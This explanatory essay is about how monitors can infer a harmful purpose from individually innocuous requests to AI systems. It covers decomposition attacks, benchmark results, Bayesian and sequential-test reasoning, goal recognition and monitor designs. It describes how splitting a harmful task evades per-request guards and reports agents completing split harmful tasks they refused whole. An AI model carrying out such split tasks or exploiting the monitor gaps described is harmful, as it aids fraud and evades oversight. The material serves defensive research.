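# Inferring a user's overall purpose from individually innocuous requests

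## How a harmful purpose can be spread over harmless requests

Developers train AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude to refuse harmful requests, and many services add a monitor, a separate system that scores how likely requests, answers or actions are to serve a harmful purpose. Many of these safeguards check one request at a time. They can miss a harmful project if a person asks for its parts separately and each part is something that ordinary people also ask for. To notice such a project, the model or the company running it has to work out what purpose the requests serve together.

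Decomposition means splitting one aim into requests that are each insufficient for it but together suffice. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, put this in symbols. Call the harmful aim $h$ and the requests $q_1, \ldots, q_k$. Then

$$\bigcup_i q_i \models h \quad \text{and} \quad q_i \not\models h \ \text{ for every } i,$$

where $\models$ means "is enough to accomplish".

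Suppose someone wants to sell fake concert tickets. Over a few days, they ask an assistant what security features concert tickets have, how to get good colour prints at home, how to take clear photos for an online listing, and how the big resale sites work. A fan who fears buying a fake might ask about the security features, and anyone with a printer or a spare ticket might ask the other questions. In this simplified example, the four answers together are enough to make a fake ticket and find a buyer, but no single answer is.

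Legitimate projects have the same structure. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, give the example of someone building a robot who asks about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration in separate places. Like the ticket forger's questions, these differ in subject but serve one aim that the user may never state. People do most large tasks this way. A monitor that only detected that several requests belonged to one project would flag the robot builder as readily as the ticket forger.

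The symbols leave out the step in which someone uses the answers, without which the requests accomplish nothing. Liao and colleagues include it. The service returns answers $x_1, \ldots, x_k$, and a composer $C$, which may be another model or simply the user, turns them into an output $z = C(x_1, \ldots, x_k)$. Harm occurs when $z$ falls within a set of forbidden outputs. Pooling, which means combining outside the service the answers from separate conversations or accounts, does not appear in the traffic that a monitor reads.

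*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) sets a stricter test for what counts as a decomposition attack. The service must refuse the task when someone asks for it outright, the attacker's own model must be too weak to do it unaided, and each request must be one that a filter would be right to allow if it saw nothing else. The last condition requires more than each request being insufficient to cause the harm on its own. For example, a question about copying a particular venue's hologram is not enough to sell fake tickets, but few people would call it innocuous.

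### Purpose and capability

Purpose is what the user is trying to achieve across all the requests, not what they ask for in any one of them. Capability is what an answer enables its recipient to do, whatever their purpose. For example, an explanation of ticket security features gives the same capability to a forger and to a fan worried about buying a fake.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models' behaviour, uses shoplifting as an example. The assistant should refuse to give tips for getting away with it, but should tell a shopkeeper which common methods to look out for, although a thief could use that answer too. OpenAI concedes that this is "not ideal" but argues that withholding all knowledge that could be misused would be impractical. It treats the remaining risk as human misuse, which may lead to action against the account. The same document bars detailed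 steps for making biological or chemical weapons whatever the user's reasons, so there is no need to infer a purpose for capabilities this dangerous. Inference matters for the much larger body of knowledge that is mostly useful and occasionally harmful.

A defender could add up the capabilities a user has gathered instead of guessing at the user's purpose. *Magnet* (2026), a proposal for detecting misuse across separate sessions, describes a target aim $T$ as a set of sub-capabilities $c_1, \ldots, c_n$ whose union is $T$, so the defender could track how much of $T$ the user has. This is difficult because of matched benign requests, in which a legitimate user asks for the same capability that a harmful project needs. A volunteer who prints the tickets for a school play and resells a few returned seats online might ask all four ticket questions and end up with exactly the forger's capabilities.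 Telling the two apart takes evidence about purpose, such as a wish to make the print match some other organisation's tickets.

### What the user gives away

Sometimes a user states a harmful purpose early and then makes innocuous requests. If someone asks for help selling fake tickets, gets a refusal, and then asks about home printing, the earlier request changes what the printing question means. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) makes the general point that an ordinary-looking request can mean something very different after earlier signs of distress or harmful intent.

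In other conversations the purpose emerges gradually. A user might start by asking about ticket design in general and end by asking whether a home print would fool a buyer. *TRACE* (2026), a method for assessing whole conversations, calls this narrowing "gradual escalation" and distinguishes it from "task-splitting", in which the sub-requests stay innocuous and only their combination is harmful. In gradual escalation, a late message often reveals the purpose by itself.

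Requests that become more specific over a conversation are weak evidence of a harmful purpose on their own, because honest users' requests do this too. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) models ordinary users as people who find out what they want while they talk to the assistant. Their set of requirements never shrinks from one turn to the next, $I_0 \subseteq I_1 \subseteq \dots \subseteq I_T$. For example, a user who wants a picture of a pet may discover only after seeing some drafts that the pet should be a cat. The evidence of a harmful purpose is therefore what the user ends up asking for.

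The hardest conversations are those in which the user never states the purpose, as with the four ticket questions. The user never mentions forgery, so a monitor can judge only the combination of questions, and the school-play volunteer could have asked the same combination.

### How much a monitor sees

The other limit on the inference is observation scope, which is how much a monitor covers: one request, one conversation, one account or many accounts. If the ticket seller asks all four questions in one chat, a monitor that covers that conversation has them all, but if the questions are spread over four chats, the monitor has to cover the whole account. A monitor that covers many accounts can also compare traffic from users who appear unconnected.

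Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, cite a reported fraud to argue for monitoring beyond a single conversation. People seeking remote jobs under false identities asked language models for cover letters and answers to interview questions, requests that job seekers make every day. The provider could recognise the scheme only by reasoning over many sequences of requests. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a comparable practice in which automated systems flag an account or a conversation, and trained staff then examine the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time.

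A monitor's scope can matter more than its quality. If a user states a purpose on Monday and asks the innocuous questions in a new chat on Thursday, a monitor that reads only Thursday's chat misses plain evidence that an account-wide monitor would have. Even the widest of the four scopes covers only one company's service.

### Judging requests one at a time

A filter that checks one request at a time cannot catch a harmful aim that has been split into individually harmless requests. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) introduce a benchmark called DecompBench to measure how often harmful tasks can be split this way and whether agents, which are language models that can operate software tools, then carry out the pieces. They cite a 2025 espionage campaign run through Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code as a sign that the problem already occurs in practice.

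DecompBench contains 253 harmful tasks set in a simulated workplace with databases, code repositories, file storage and chat. Nearly half concern financial crime or tampering with audit records. The researchers generated the tasks from 101 templates they wrote by hand, each a chain of dependent steps in which no single step completes the harm. GPT-4o then split each task into an average of six subtasks, for a total of 1,522.

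To check that the subtasks looked harmless, Kothamasu and colleagues showed each one on its own to three guard models, which are small models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard 4 12B labelled 97.3% of the subtasks benign, Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B 96.5% and Granite Guardian 4.1 8B 97.0%. On a sample of 150 subtasks, a human annotator agreed with the guards at least 94% of the time. Even if every flagged subtask had come from a different task, no guard would have flagged a subtask in much more than a fifth of the 253 tasks.

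The researchers then gave seven agents each task twice, once whole and once as a series of subtasks, and cleared the conversation history between subtasks. If an agent refused any subtask, they counted the split task as refused. "Completed" in the table below means the agent met every condition of the harmful goal.

| Agent | Whole task refused | Split task refused | Whole task completed | Split task completed |
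|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol completed fewer split tasks than their makers' smaller models did, but refusals explain only part of this. Across the seven agents, refusals account for between 3% and 32% of the split tasks that fell short. In the rest, the agent tried and made errors, which the researchers attribute to overthinking in the two stronger models. They also tested a small Llama model with its tendency to refuse removed. It refused none of the tasks when given them whole, but it completed none either, which suggests that someone with a harmful aim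 would still turn to a well-guarded model because it is more capable.

These figures come from conditions that favoured the attacker. Kothamasu and colleagues designed the tasks to split into harmless pieces. On MT-AgentRisk, an older benchmark without that design, splitting made less difference, reducing Claude Haiku 4.5's refusal rate from 54.5% of tasks to 19.5%. Clearing the history also meant that each agent saw only one request at a time, so the experiment cannot show how the same agents would have behaved with all six subtasks in view.

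Results vary across other studies. Liao and colleagues split 600 harmful aims into five questions each and put them to eight models, which answered about 90% of the questions without any refusal. GPT-5.2 partly refused 19% of them, but the researchers warn that a partial refusal can still leave usable fragments. Models answered less often when Brown and colleagues split up difficult biology questions that safety-trained models refuse. GPT-5 answered 48% of the sub-questions, against about 1% of the originals, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42% against 3%. Subject matter may explain some of the gap, since developers train models to be cautious about biology. Evaluators have also been slow to look beyond single requests. Of the thirteen test sets of malicious coding prompts that *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reviews, ten contain only single requests and just one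 covers aims split over a dialogue.

### The Las Vegas case

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army soldier, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, causing minor injuries to seven bystanders. Police said he had used ChatGPT in his planning. According to the Associated Press article *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025), he asked about explosive targets (presumably the kind sold for target shooting), the speed of certain rounds of ammunition, and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Brown and colleagues present the case as an example of decomposition, and the reported questions do look harmless one by one.

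The requests look less innocent in fuller accounts of what the police released. In ABC News' *Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion suspect used ChatGPT to plan attack* (2025), police say he asked how much explosive he needed and what would set it off, and that he asked about ammunition to learn whether a shot would ignite the material. The Verge's *Las Vegas police release ChatGPT logs from the suspect* (2025) also lists questions about detonation, as well as questions about where to buy guns and fireworks legally on his route. Questions about detonating explosives are worrying by themselves, unlike questions about fireworks law, so this is at best a partial case of decomposition.

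He asked the questions over about one hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT was used to plan Cybertruck explosion outside Trump hotel*, so a monitor that covered his account would probably have had all of them together. It would have found a strong interest in setting off explosives with a gun, but none of the questions in these reports mentions the hotel, the vehicle or a wish to hurt anyone. A target shooter or a thriller writer might have asked much the same. The plan may not have been settled, either. Police told ABC News that a document on his phone showed his intentions constantly changing, and that he had earlier considered the Grand Canyon.

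It is also unclear how much a refusal would have changed. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given him information already public on the internet, along with warnings against illegal activity. Days later, The Verge found that ChatGPT still answered the same questions and that most search methods would turn up the answers. Experts interviewed by the Las Vegas Review-Journal for *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) disagreed about whether ChatGPT's part in the plan was concerning.

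### Measuring a monitor

Researchers compare monitors using a few standard measures. Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 conversations, 100 of which belong to harmful projects, and produces the following invented results.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign cases that it flags, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, 80 of 125, or 64%. If every DecompBench subtask counts as a harmful case, the three guard models had a recall of roughly 3%.

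Most monitors produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold for flagging. Lowering that threshold raises recall and usually the false-positive rate. A monitor that flagged everything would have perfect recall but be useless, so a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate. Pramod and colleagues report recall with the false-positive rate held below 10%, reasoning that an operator can tolerate stopping or escalating only a small fraction of benign traffic.

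AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures a monitor's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the probability that the monitor scores a random harmful case above a random benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. If the monitor in the table only output "flagged" or "not flagged", and ties counted as half, its AUC would be 0.875, because only the harmful case is flagged in 76% of pairs and another 23% are ties. AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones that would flag half of all honest users, so a monitor with a high AUC can still have poor recall at a false-positive rate that an operator would accept.

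Precision depends on the base rate, the share of traffic that is harmful, which the monitor does not control. In the table, one conversation in ten is harmful. Pramod and colleagues note that misuse is rare in the real world but not in benchmarks built to study it. If recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, precision falls steeply as harmful cases become rarer.

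## Working out a purpose from a sequence of requests

The rarity of harmful users matters just as much when a monitor judges a single user. Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine that rarity with what the user has asked. If $h_1, \ldots, h_m$ are the purposes a user might have and $E$ is the evidence, here the requests so far, then

$$P(h_j \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid h_j)\,P(h_j)}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} P(E \mid h_i)\,P(h_i)}.$$

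$P(h_j)$ is the base rate of a purpose, and $P(E \mid h_j)$ is the probability that someone with that purpose would send those requests. The result, the posterior probability $P(h_j \mid E)$, is the probability of that purpose once the monitor has taken the requests into account.

Often only two purposes are serious candidates, in which case odds are easier to work with than probabilities. The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before seeing it, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one purpose than under the other.

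### The ticket questions in numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 0.01% of a service's users are forgers and 0.2% are people who organise small events, like the school-play volunteer. Half the people in each group send all four ticket questions (about security features, home printing, listing photos and resale sites), compared with one in a million of everyone else. Among those who send all four, half the forgers then ask for help making a print match another organisation's tickets. Only 1% of the organisers do, perhaps because they print for a partner venue.

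| Group | Users per million | Send all four questions | Also send the fifth request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgers | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Event organisers | 2,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Everyone else | 997,900 | about 1 | 0 |

Of the 1,051 people who send all four questions, 50 are forgers, so the posterior probability of forgery is about 4.8%. It is this low even though a forger is 500,000 times as likely to send all four as someone in the "everyone else" group, and about 500 times as likely as a randomly chosen honest user. A monitor that flagged everyone who sent all four would have a false-positive rate of only 0.1%, yet about 19 in 20 of the people it flagged would be honest.

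More questions of the same kind would not help distinguish forgers from organisers. If both groups ask about seat numbering equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1, and there is still one forger for every 20 organisers. The fifth request changes the odds from 1:20 to 50:20, because forgers are 50 times more likely than organisers to make it. The probability of forgery is then about 71%.

So the evidence has to distinguish the harmful project from the legitimate project most like it, not just from average traffic. A monitor that left organisers out of its list of purposes would compare 50 forgers with one other user and put the probability of forgery at 98% instead of 4.8%. If the figure for everyone else were a hundred times higher, the correct probability would fall only to 4.3%, whereas doubling the number of organisers would roughly halve it.

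Researchers can run into the same problem when their benign test conversations differ from the harmful ones in some way unrelated to purpose. In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) tried to predict attacks from the path a conversation takes through an embedding space, a numerical map in which texts with similar meanings lie close together. Simple classifiers were nearly perfect, but largely because their inputs included the number of turns. Without it, they could still predict attacks, but less well. The number of turns wouldn't help distinguish forgers from organisers if organisers' conversations were just as long.

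*TRACE* includes a partial remedy for monitors that are language models. Its instructions tell the model to set out the strongest benign and harmful readings before scoring anything, and to consider whether a reasonable person with the stated purpose would ask these questions in this order. This makes the model less likely to overlook the event organiser. The model still has to judge how common such people are, and the answer in the ticket example depends on that.

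### Requests that come in clusters

The calculation above treated the four questions as a single piece of evidence. Scoring each request separately and multiplying the likelihood ratios is correct only if, among people with the same purpose, sending one request makes another neither more nor less likely. Real requests come in clusters, since someone who asks one question about a subject usually has others.

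Suppose the user splits the fifth request into three questions, about the other ticket's colours, lettering and layout. Each question is 50 times likelier from a forger than from an organiser. Multiplying gives $50^3 = 125{,}000$, which would raise the probability of forgery from 4.8% to 99.98%. But if everyone who asks one of these questions asks all three, the same 25 forgers and 10 organisers are behind them, and the probability is still 71%. The correct calculation conditions each request on the ones before it. With $F$ for forger and $O$ for organiser,

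$$\frac{P(q_1,q_2,q_3 \mid F)}{P(q_1,q_2,q_3 \mid O)} = \frac{P(q_1 \mid F)}{P(q_1 \mid O)} \cdot \frac{P(q_2 \mid q_1, F)}{P(q_2 \mid q_1, O)} \cdot \frac{P(q_3 \mid q_1, q_2, F)}{P(q_3 \mid q_1, q_2, O)} = 50 \cdot 1 \cdot 1.$$

The error is in the estimate for organisers. Multiplying the probabilities of the separate questions implies that one in a million organisers would ask all three, when in fact one in a hundred does.

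Multiplication can also understate suspicion, which matters particularly for decomposition. Suppose one organiser in ten sends each of two requests, but only one in a thousand sends both, because the requests belong to different kinds of event. Half of all forgers send both, and the other half send neither. Multiplying the separate ratios gives $5 \times 5 = 25$, while the true ratio for the pair is $0.5 / 0.001 = 500$. A monitor that scores requests separately will miss a harmful project whose parts are all common but rarely occur together.

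To avoid both errors, an operator needs to know how often honest people send particular combinations of requests. That is much harder to estimate than the frequency of single requests because there are so many combinations. If a service sorted its traffic into 1,000 kinds of request, there would be about 41 billion possible sets of four.

Statisticians often work with the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, called the weight of evidence, because the weights of independent pieces of evidence can be added together. *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (2024) uses it to explain why a program inferred one goal rather than another. A person reviewing a flagged account could break down the evidence in the same way. For telling a forger from an organiser, the four ticket questions have a weight of zero, and all the weight comes from the request to match another organisation's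 ticket.

### Deciding when there is enough evidence

Because requests arrive one at a time, a monitor also needs a rule for when to stop waiting and decide. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, gave the classic rule, the sequential probability ratio test. It compares two hypotheses, here that the user is an organiser ($H_0$) or a forger ($H_1$). It keeps a running likelihood ratio that starts at $\lambda_0 = 1$, and each new request $X_n$ updates it:

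$$\lambda_n = \lambda_{n-1} \cdot \frac{P(X_n \mid F)}{P(X_n \mid O)}.$$

The fraction compares how likely a forger and an organiser are to send that request. The monitor uses two thresholds, $A$ and $B$, with $A < 1 < B$. It flags the user if $\lambda_n$ reaches $B$, clears the user if $\lambda_n$ falls to $A$, and otherwise waits for another request.

The thresholds follow from the error rates that the operator will accept. Let $\alpha$ be the probability of flagging an organiser and $\beta$ the probability of clearing a forger. Inequalities in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* lead to the usual approximate settings

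$$A = \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}, \qquad B = \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha$ at 1% and $\beta$ at 10%, $B$ is 90 and $A$ is about 0.1. If forgers are 50 times as likely as the other group to send a particular request, one such request would leave the test undecided, but two independent ones would settle it. Questions that both groups ask equally often don't change $\lambda_n$, so a user who asks only these never reaches either threshold.

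Lower error rates mean a longer wait. If each request from a forger raises the natural logarithm of $\lambda_n$ by 0.5 on average, the encyclopedia's formula for the average length of the test implies that the monitor needs about 8 requests to reach a decision on a forger. Cutting $\alpha$ from 1% to 0.01% raises this to about 16. This only doubles the wait for a hundredfold drop in false positives, but 16 requests may still be too many, since the ticket forger needs only four answers and the split tasks in DecompBench averaged six parts. The user can also stop at any time, whereas Wald's test assumes that more observations are always available.

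Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test, whichever hypothesis is true. Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, compared it with a test that fixes the number of observations in advance, modelling the evidence as a steady drift with random noise. They calculated that when the two error rates are equal, the sequential test needs 36% to 75% fewer observations on average. The reduction is 51% when both error rates are 5%.

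A monitor's error rates would usually be unequal, because an operator can tolerate missing some forgers but cannot flag many honest users. Doerks and colleagues found that with unequal rates the saving can almost vanish for whichever hypothesis takes longer to confirm. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of 10%, their formulas give a saving of about 76% for honest users but only 38% for harmful ones, so the test would clear organisers faster than it would identify forgers.

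Requests in real conversations can depend on one another. The error guarantees still hold if the monitor uses the correct joint ratio, but that ratio is harder to compute, and the formula for the average delay no longer applies. Many users also fit neither hypothesis exactly. For users somewhere in between, such as an organiser who resells seats at a large mark-up, the test can take longer on average than one with a fixed number of observations.

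The error rate $\alpha$ also doesn't account for the base rate. If the test wrongly flagged 1% of honest users in the ticket example, it would flag about 10,000 of them along with 90 forgers. An operator who wants a flagged user to have a 90% probability of being a forger has to consider the prior odds when setting $B$. The odds are 1:20 after the four questions, so the later requests would need a combined likelihood ratio of 180 to reach that probability.

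### Goal recognition

The calculations so far require the probability that each kind of user will send each request, and operators rarely have such figures. Methods from automated planning, the branch of AI that looks for sequences of actions to reach a goal, can derive these probabilities from a model of the task. Meneguzzi and Pereira (2021), in *A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning*, define goal recognition as inferring an agent's goal from a set of hypotheses, given a model of how the environment works and a sequence of observations of the agent's behaviour.

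Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, start from the idea that people tend to prefer cheap ways of reaching their goals. For each possible goal $G$ and sequence of observed actions $O$, a planning program finds the cost of the cheapest plan that includes those actions in order, $c(G,O)$, and of the cheapest plan that does not, $c(G,\overline{O})$. The difference between the two costs determines the likelihood:

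$$\Delta = c(G,O) - c(G,\overline{O}), \qquad P(O \mid G) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\gamma \Delta}}.$$

The positive constant $\gamma$ sets how strongly the agent prefers lower-cost plans. Bayes' rule then combines these likelihoods with the base rates of the goals.

In the paper's main example, someone walks across a grid towards one of six places, with straight moves of length 1 and diagonal moves of length $\sqrt{2}$. The first six moves are a sensible route to some of the places and a long detour to others. For place A, the shortest route that includes the observed moves is about 3.2 longer than the shortest route without them, while for place C the difference is about 0.8. With $\gamma$ set to 1 and equal base rates, C is about 7.6 times as probable as A. The walker eventually reaches place E by an indirect route. An earlier version of the method, which allowed only perfectly efficient plans,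 would have ruled out all six places.

Two features of this approach carry over to conversations. First, it calculates one likelihood for the whole sequence, so it does not depend on multiplying ratios for related actions. Second, an action is stronger evidence for a goal that requires it than for one that merely allows it. If a walker's first step is straight ahead, a destination directly ahead becomes more probable than destinations off to either side, even if that step is also on an efficient route to them. Similarly, a question whose answer is necessary for a forgery project is better evidence of that project than one whose answer would merely be useful.

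Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on several sets of problems, including one about computer intrusion with an average of 15 possible goals. With only 10% of the intruder's actions visible, the method always ranked the true goal first, though an average of 1.8 goals tied for first place. With half the actions visible, it always singled out the true goal. But every goal on the list was an attack or a combination of attacks, so the experiment didn't test whether the method could tell an intruder from a system administrator doing similar things for good reasons. The simulated intruders also followed efficient plans drawn from the same model that the method used to infer their goals.

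### How long a goal can stay hidden

A related question is how far someone can get before their actions reveal their goal. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, call this worst-case distinctiveness. A sequence of actions $\pi$ is non-distinctive if it could be the start of an optimal plan for at least two different goals, and the measure is the length of the longest such sequence:

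$$\mathrm{wcd} = \max_{\pi \text{ non-distinctive}} |\pi|.$$

Their example is an airport hall with domestic gates on one side and international gates on the other. A passenger can walk four steps straight ahead before having to turn, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4. A single well-placed barrier reduces it to 0 by making passengers turn at once, without lengthening anyone's shortest route.

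In the ticket example, the forger and the school-play volunteer can both begin with the same four questions, so a monitor would need more than four requests to tell them apart. If the forger needs nothing else from the service, the project ends before the forger makes a revealing request. Some purposes may be impossible to tell apart, however many requests a monitor reads.

The airport barrier suggests that a service could be designed to make honest and harmful projects diverge earlier without slowing honest users down, though this will not always be possible. When Keren and colleagues searched for actions to remove from four sets of planning problems, they lowered the worst-case distinctiveness in 9% to 47% of the problems, depending on the set. In the rest, the search either found no improvement or ran out of time.

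Small departures from efficient behaviour can also keep a goal hidden for longer. *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2019) allows passengers up to two unnecessary steps. This raises the airport's worst-case distinctiveness from 4 to 6. The single barrier no longer helps, and it takes three barriers to bring the figure back to 0. The paper also considers missing sensors, which can leave a goal hidden even when the agent does something that only that goal would explain. A monitor that covers only one conversation has the same problem when the revealing request is in another.

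### Where the assumptions fail

In *What's the Context?*, Masters and Vered (2021) identify 20 assumptions that goal recognition researchers often make, sometimes without stating them. Several do not hold when people talk freely to an AI system.

Goal-recognition methods choose from a list of possible goals supplied in advance. There is no complete list of the reasons people use a chatbot, and leaving out one common legitimate reason can raise the estimated probability of forgery from 4.8% to 98%. A monitor built on a language model can come up with possible purposes itself, but it can still miss the right one. Researchers also often give all goals the same base rate, as Ramírez and Geffner did in their experiments. Treating forgers and organisers as equally common would put the probability of forgery at about 50%.

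The assumption of near-rational action also fits poorly, because asking an extra question takes a user almost no effort. If it took none, a user could add questions to any plan without raising its cost, so $\Delta$ in Ramírez and Geffner's formula could never be above zero. $P(O \mid G)$ would then lie between one half and 1 for every goal. No series of questions could be more than twice as likely under one goal as under another, and odds of 1:20 could rise no higher than 1:10. Real people do not ask questions at random, so their questions are more informative than this calculation implies, but extracting that information requires knowledge of what people actually ask rather than a calculation of efficient plans. Masters and Vered add that observers usually judge rationality by their own estimate of costs, so someone with different priorities can look irrational.

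Most methods also assume that the user has a single, fixed goal. Users often work out what they want as they go, and the Las Vegas attacker's plans reportedly kept changing. An estimate based on all of a user's requests may therefore describe a purpose the user has since dropped.

Finally, most work on goal recognition assumes that the agent does not know or care that anyone is watching. Masters and Vered distinguish this case from those in which the agent tries to make its intentions clear or tries to hide them. Keren and colleagues limit their 2019 framework to agents whose behaviour the observer does not affect. A chatbot service has users of all three kinds. Many honest users explain what they are doing because it gets them better answers, but a forger can give the same explanation. The forger also has a reason to avoid the one request that would be strong evidence, so the absence of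 that request is only weak evidence that a user is innocent.

### Keeping a ledger of capabilities

A defender can avoid many of these problems by keeping a ledger of the sub-capabilities already supplied, of the kind that the *Magnet* proposal describes. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) develops a related measure. It scores how much a whole collection of answers adds to what an adversary already believes about a forbidden subject, rather than classing each answer as acceptable or unacceptable.

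Keeping a ledger does not require guessing the user's motives, so a false explanation does not change its entries. Related requests also cause fewer problems, because three questions that yield the same capability fill only one entry. The ledger also works for users who have not decided what to do with the answers, because the answers are just as useful if they later decide to cause harm.

This method's main weakness is that it cannot tell the forger from the school-play volunteer, whose benign requests fill the same entries. Someone also has to list the parts of each harmful project in advance, and there may be several ways to carry out each project.

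A ledger also leaves out whatever the user has from other sources. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, describes the path to harm as a ladder. Each actor starts with some of the rungs, AI adds others, and the actor still needs the missing ones to cause the harm. A ledger covers only the rungs that the service added. An experienced printer may need only one answer to start forging tickets, while a novice with all four answers may still be unable to produce a convincing forgery.

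Estimating purpose and keeping a ledger miss different cases. An estimate can assign a low probability of harm to someone who then receives every part of a dangerous project, as it would for most people who ask the four ticket questions. It can also flag someone who talks openly of selling fake tickets but has asked for nothing that would help. A ledger would miss that person because it would have no entries for them.

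The two approaches can work together, because the ledger shows how much is at stake if the suspicion is right. If forgers and event organisers ask the ticket questions equally often, the odds of forgery are the same after four questions as after one, but the fourth answer completes the set. An operator might accept a 5% chance of forgery for the early answers and look more closely before giving the last one. Most of the people it looked at more closely would still be event organisers.

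## Monitors that read the whole conversation

Most of the monitors that researchers have built for conversations are either language models that read the conversation and return a score, or small neural networks trained on conversations labelled harmful or benign. They rarely calculate explicit probabilities like those in the ticket example.

Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor by three design choices. The view is the part of the conversation the monitor reads, which can be narrower than its observation scope. For example, a monitor might follow a whole conversation but read only the user's messages. The cadence is how often it scores the conversation, such as after every message or only after the assistant's. The scoring function turns what the monitor has read into a number, and the monitor flags the conversation the first time that number reaches a threshold.

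### Combining scores for single turns

The simplest way to monitor a whole conversation is to score each turn separately and combine the scores. Averaging them works badly. If nine turns have a risk score of 0.1 and one has a score of 0.9, the average is only 0.18, and more turns at 0.1 would lower it further.

Taking the highest score would give 0.9, which is fine when one turn reveals the user's purpose. But a decomposition may have no such turn, and if all ten turns score 0.1, the highest score is also 0.1.

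A third option is to treat each score as an independent chance of harm and calculate the probability that at least one turn is harmful. Ten turns at 0.1 then score $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$, which looks more promising, but an honest conversation with 30 such turns would score about 0.96, the same as the ten-turn conversation with one turn at 0.9.

All three methods discard the subject of each request before combining the scores. Four questions about tickets and four unrelated questions get the same total if their individual scores match. To detect a decomposition, a monitor has to keep some of the content of earlier turns until it reads the later ones.

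### Giving a model the full history

The most direct way to do this is to show a language model everything said so far. Pramod and colleagues tested several versions. Their purpose monitor reads the conversation after each new message and rates, from 1 to 10, how malicious the tasks' overall intention is. Their action monitor reads the same history but rates only what the assistant is doing now. In the ticket example, the purpose monitor would assess what the four questions are for, while the action monitor would assess whether explaining print settings is harmful given the earlier questions.

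The quote monitor uses two model calls. The first picks out at least five passages that bear on whether the conversation is suspicious. The second scores the conversation using only those passages and the user's first message. This keeps irrelevant text out of the final judgement, but anything the first call misses is lost.

The hypothesis monitor comes closest to goal recognition. It reads the user's messages and the results of any software tools, lists up to five hypotheses about the user's goal, and gives each a probability of harm. Its score is the highest of these probabilities. For the ticket questions, it might list a worried fan, an event organiser and a forger.

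Using the worst hypothesis is risky, though. If the model rates how harmful each goal would be, the score will be high whenever it can generate one bad explanation, which is easy for the ticket questions. Bayes' rule would also weight each goal by its probability, which was only about 4.8% for forgery in that example.

Rereading the full history after every message takes a lot of compute. In a conversation of 30 messages of 100 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), reading each message once takes 3,000 tokens, but rereading everything after each message takes 46,500. Writing out the reasoning adds more tokens. With the model Qwen3.6 27B, the hypothesis monitor wrote about 52,600 tokens per conversation.

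The extra reasoning did not reliably help. Pramod and colleagues tried four other prompts with and without step-by-step reasoning. On Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a small Google model, reasoning raised AUC by 0.013 to 0.036. On Qwen3.6 27B, it lowered AUC by 0.004 to 0.024 and produced 38 to 113 times as much output.

### Keeping a running state

A monitor can avoid rereading if it keeps a summary of the conversation and updates it at each turn. Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, built such a monitor from two small networks. One converts the user's latest message into an embedding $e_t$. The other, a recurrent network, combines this with the state $h_{t-1}$ left over from earlier turns:

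$$h_t = h_{t-1} + z_t \odot (\tilde{h}_t - h_{t-1}).$$

Here $\tilde{h}_t$ is a proposed new state, $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and each entry of $z_t$ lies between 0 and 1. The network keeps the old value where $z_t$ is near 0 and replaces it with the proposed one where $z_t$ is near 1. It calculates $z_t$ from the old state and the new message, using weights learned from about 437,000 conversations, roughly a fifth of them malicious. The state is always 2,048 numbers, however long the conversation gets.

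A final classifier uses both the state and the latest embedding, so that a blatant request still stands out after a long harmless conversation. The state is hard to interpret, so someone reviewing a flagged user could not tell from its numbers which requests had raised the score.

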